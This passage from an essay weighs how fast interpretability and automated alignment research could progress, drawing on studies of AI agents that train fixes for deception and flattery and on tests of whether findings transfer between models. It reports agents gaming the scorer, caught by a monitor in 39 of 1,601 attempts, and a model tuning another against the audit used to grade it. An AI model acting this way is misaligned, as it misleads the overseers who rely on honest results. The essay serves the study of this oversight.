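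The 14-day rule exempts safety research, so for two weeks the newest model can work on safety but not on capabilities, which changes the relative speed of the two.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, and probably an agreement with China. Neither he nor Amodei uses the pace of earlier sciences to estimate how many years are needed. Amodei was optimistic in 2025 largely because researchers could trace a model's steps and identify millions of concepts inside it, which they could not do a year earlier.

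### What automated researchers have done

The strongest reason to expect a shorter schedule is that AI systems now do part of the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduces failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

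Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, is a fuller test. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write it up, a monitor would check the code, and the agent would then train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum.

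The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The check for lost abilities was fairly loose, though. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because the samples were small.

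For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Anthropic's own summary compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

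One test came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

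Some of the agents' methods came from interpretability. On flattery, they steered the model's activations to produce cleaner training examples, and on disguised harmful requests they edited a direction linked to refusal. Sharing results also seems to have helped. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on flattery instead of 23.3%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

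A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The *Alignment Science Blog* describes another worry, that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

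### If capabilities speed up as well

The same agents can help developers build stronger models. Suppose a reliable scan is seven years away and dangerous capabilities are three years away, so the scan is four years late. If automation doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the scan arrives after 3.5 years and the capabilities after 1.5, so the scan is two years late. A two-year slowdown would then be enough if interpretability research continued at full speed. But if capability research became four times faster and interpretability research only twice as fast, the scan would be 2.75 years late.

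Chen and colleagues expect something like the second case. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some of the harder failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs.

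### Whether findings outlive the model

Researchers studying sickle haemoglobin in 1998 had the same molecule to work on as those in 1949, but AI developers can release new models within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models 48 days later, according to Tech Trenches. A slow investigation of one model is of little use to its developer unless the findings also apply to the next one.

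*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models do a task by the same method without first identifying the method. The test alters the parts of one model that play no role in the task, which should produce variants that still use the original method. If the second model's activations resemble the variants' activations about as closely as the first model's do, the two models probably share a method. The test separated six hand-built solutions to a number puzzle, with an average score of only 0.01 between those that sort the numbers and those that count them.

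They then tried the test on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, with models from two open families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Similarity averaged 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two families. By this test, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was equivalent to one with 160 million, so a researcher could have studied the small one to learn how the large one does this task.

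That is good news for anyone who wants to study small models first, but the models are old, the task is simple, and earlier researchers had already found the relevant components. A developer's next commercial model also differs from its predecessor in more than size. It may have new training data and a new training procedure, so findings about the predecessor may apply only in part.

Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding should carry over from one model to another. He distinguishes several properties of a component that might carry over: what it does, when it forms in training, where it sits, how it connects to other components, and what region of the weights it occupies. In the Pythia models he studied, attention to the previous token appeared earlier in training and was stronger in larger models. A researcher could therefore expect the next model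 to have a component that attends to the previous token, without knowing which component it would be.

Repeating a search is less of a problem if it is automated. An automated analysis that takes two days can be rerun for every release, even if releases are seven weeks apart, but one that takes a team two years cannot. Chen's training methods carried over to larger models in a similar way, because they could be rerun on the new model.

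### Waiting for experiments and waiting for ideas

Four rows of the table include a date for the mechanism, so their intervals can be divided roughly into the years before and after it was known. For germs, 200 of the 209 years came before Koch's demonstration, and for insulin, 97 of the 113 came before the genetic code was deciphered. The years before the mechanism was known were 39 of 88 for sickle cell disease and 3 of 10 for HIV protease. If everything after the mechanism had gone ten times faster, the four intervals would have been about 201, 99, 44 and 4 years.

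The division is crude, because much of the work that led to a mechanism was also laboratory work, hardly anyone was working on the problem for long periods, and wrong ideas persisted after the mechanism was found, as with Donald Abraham's long mistake about haemoglobin. But it separates delays that faster experiments would have shortened from delays they would not. Chemists needed years to make and test relatives of vanillin, and a machine that made them faster would have saved some of those years. More shock experiments, however fast, would not have corrected Seligman and Maier's account of learned helplessness, because correcting it took a test that could distinguish it from its rival.

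Automation is likely to shorten the first kind of delay. In interpretability, much of that delay has already gone because experiments take minutes, and what remains is largely human labour. Amodei wrote in 2025 that his company had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions. Agents that trace and check circuits could greatly speed up this work.

The evidence that agents will supply missing ideas is weaker. In Chen's study, 98% of the methods for flattery used one published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. When the researchers accepted only proposals that another model judged novel, the winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on flattery and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, well above those of the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse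 on flattery. So the agents can depart from familiar methods when required to, and the results are sometimes better.

Agents still need a score they can try to improve. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised, and that without a benchmark they have nothing to work towards. Interpretability has no agreed score for whether an explanation is right, and several explanations can fit the same network. People would have to settle what counts as a good explanation and build several independent tests of it, perhaps including blind predictions on secret prompts, before agents could search thousands of methods for one that passes. This preparation is conceptual, so automation may not speed it up much, but people can start it without waiting for a more powerful model.
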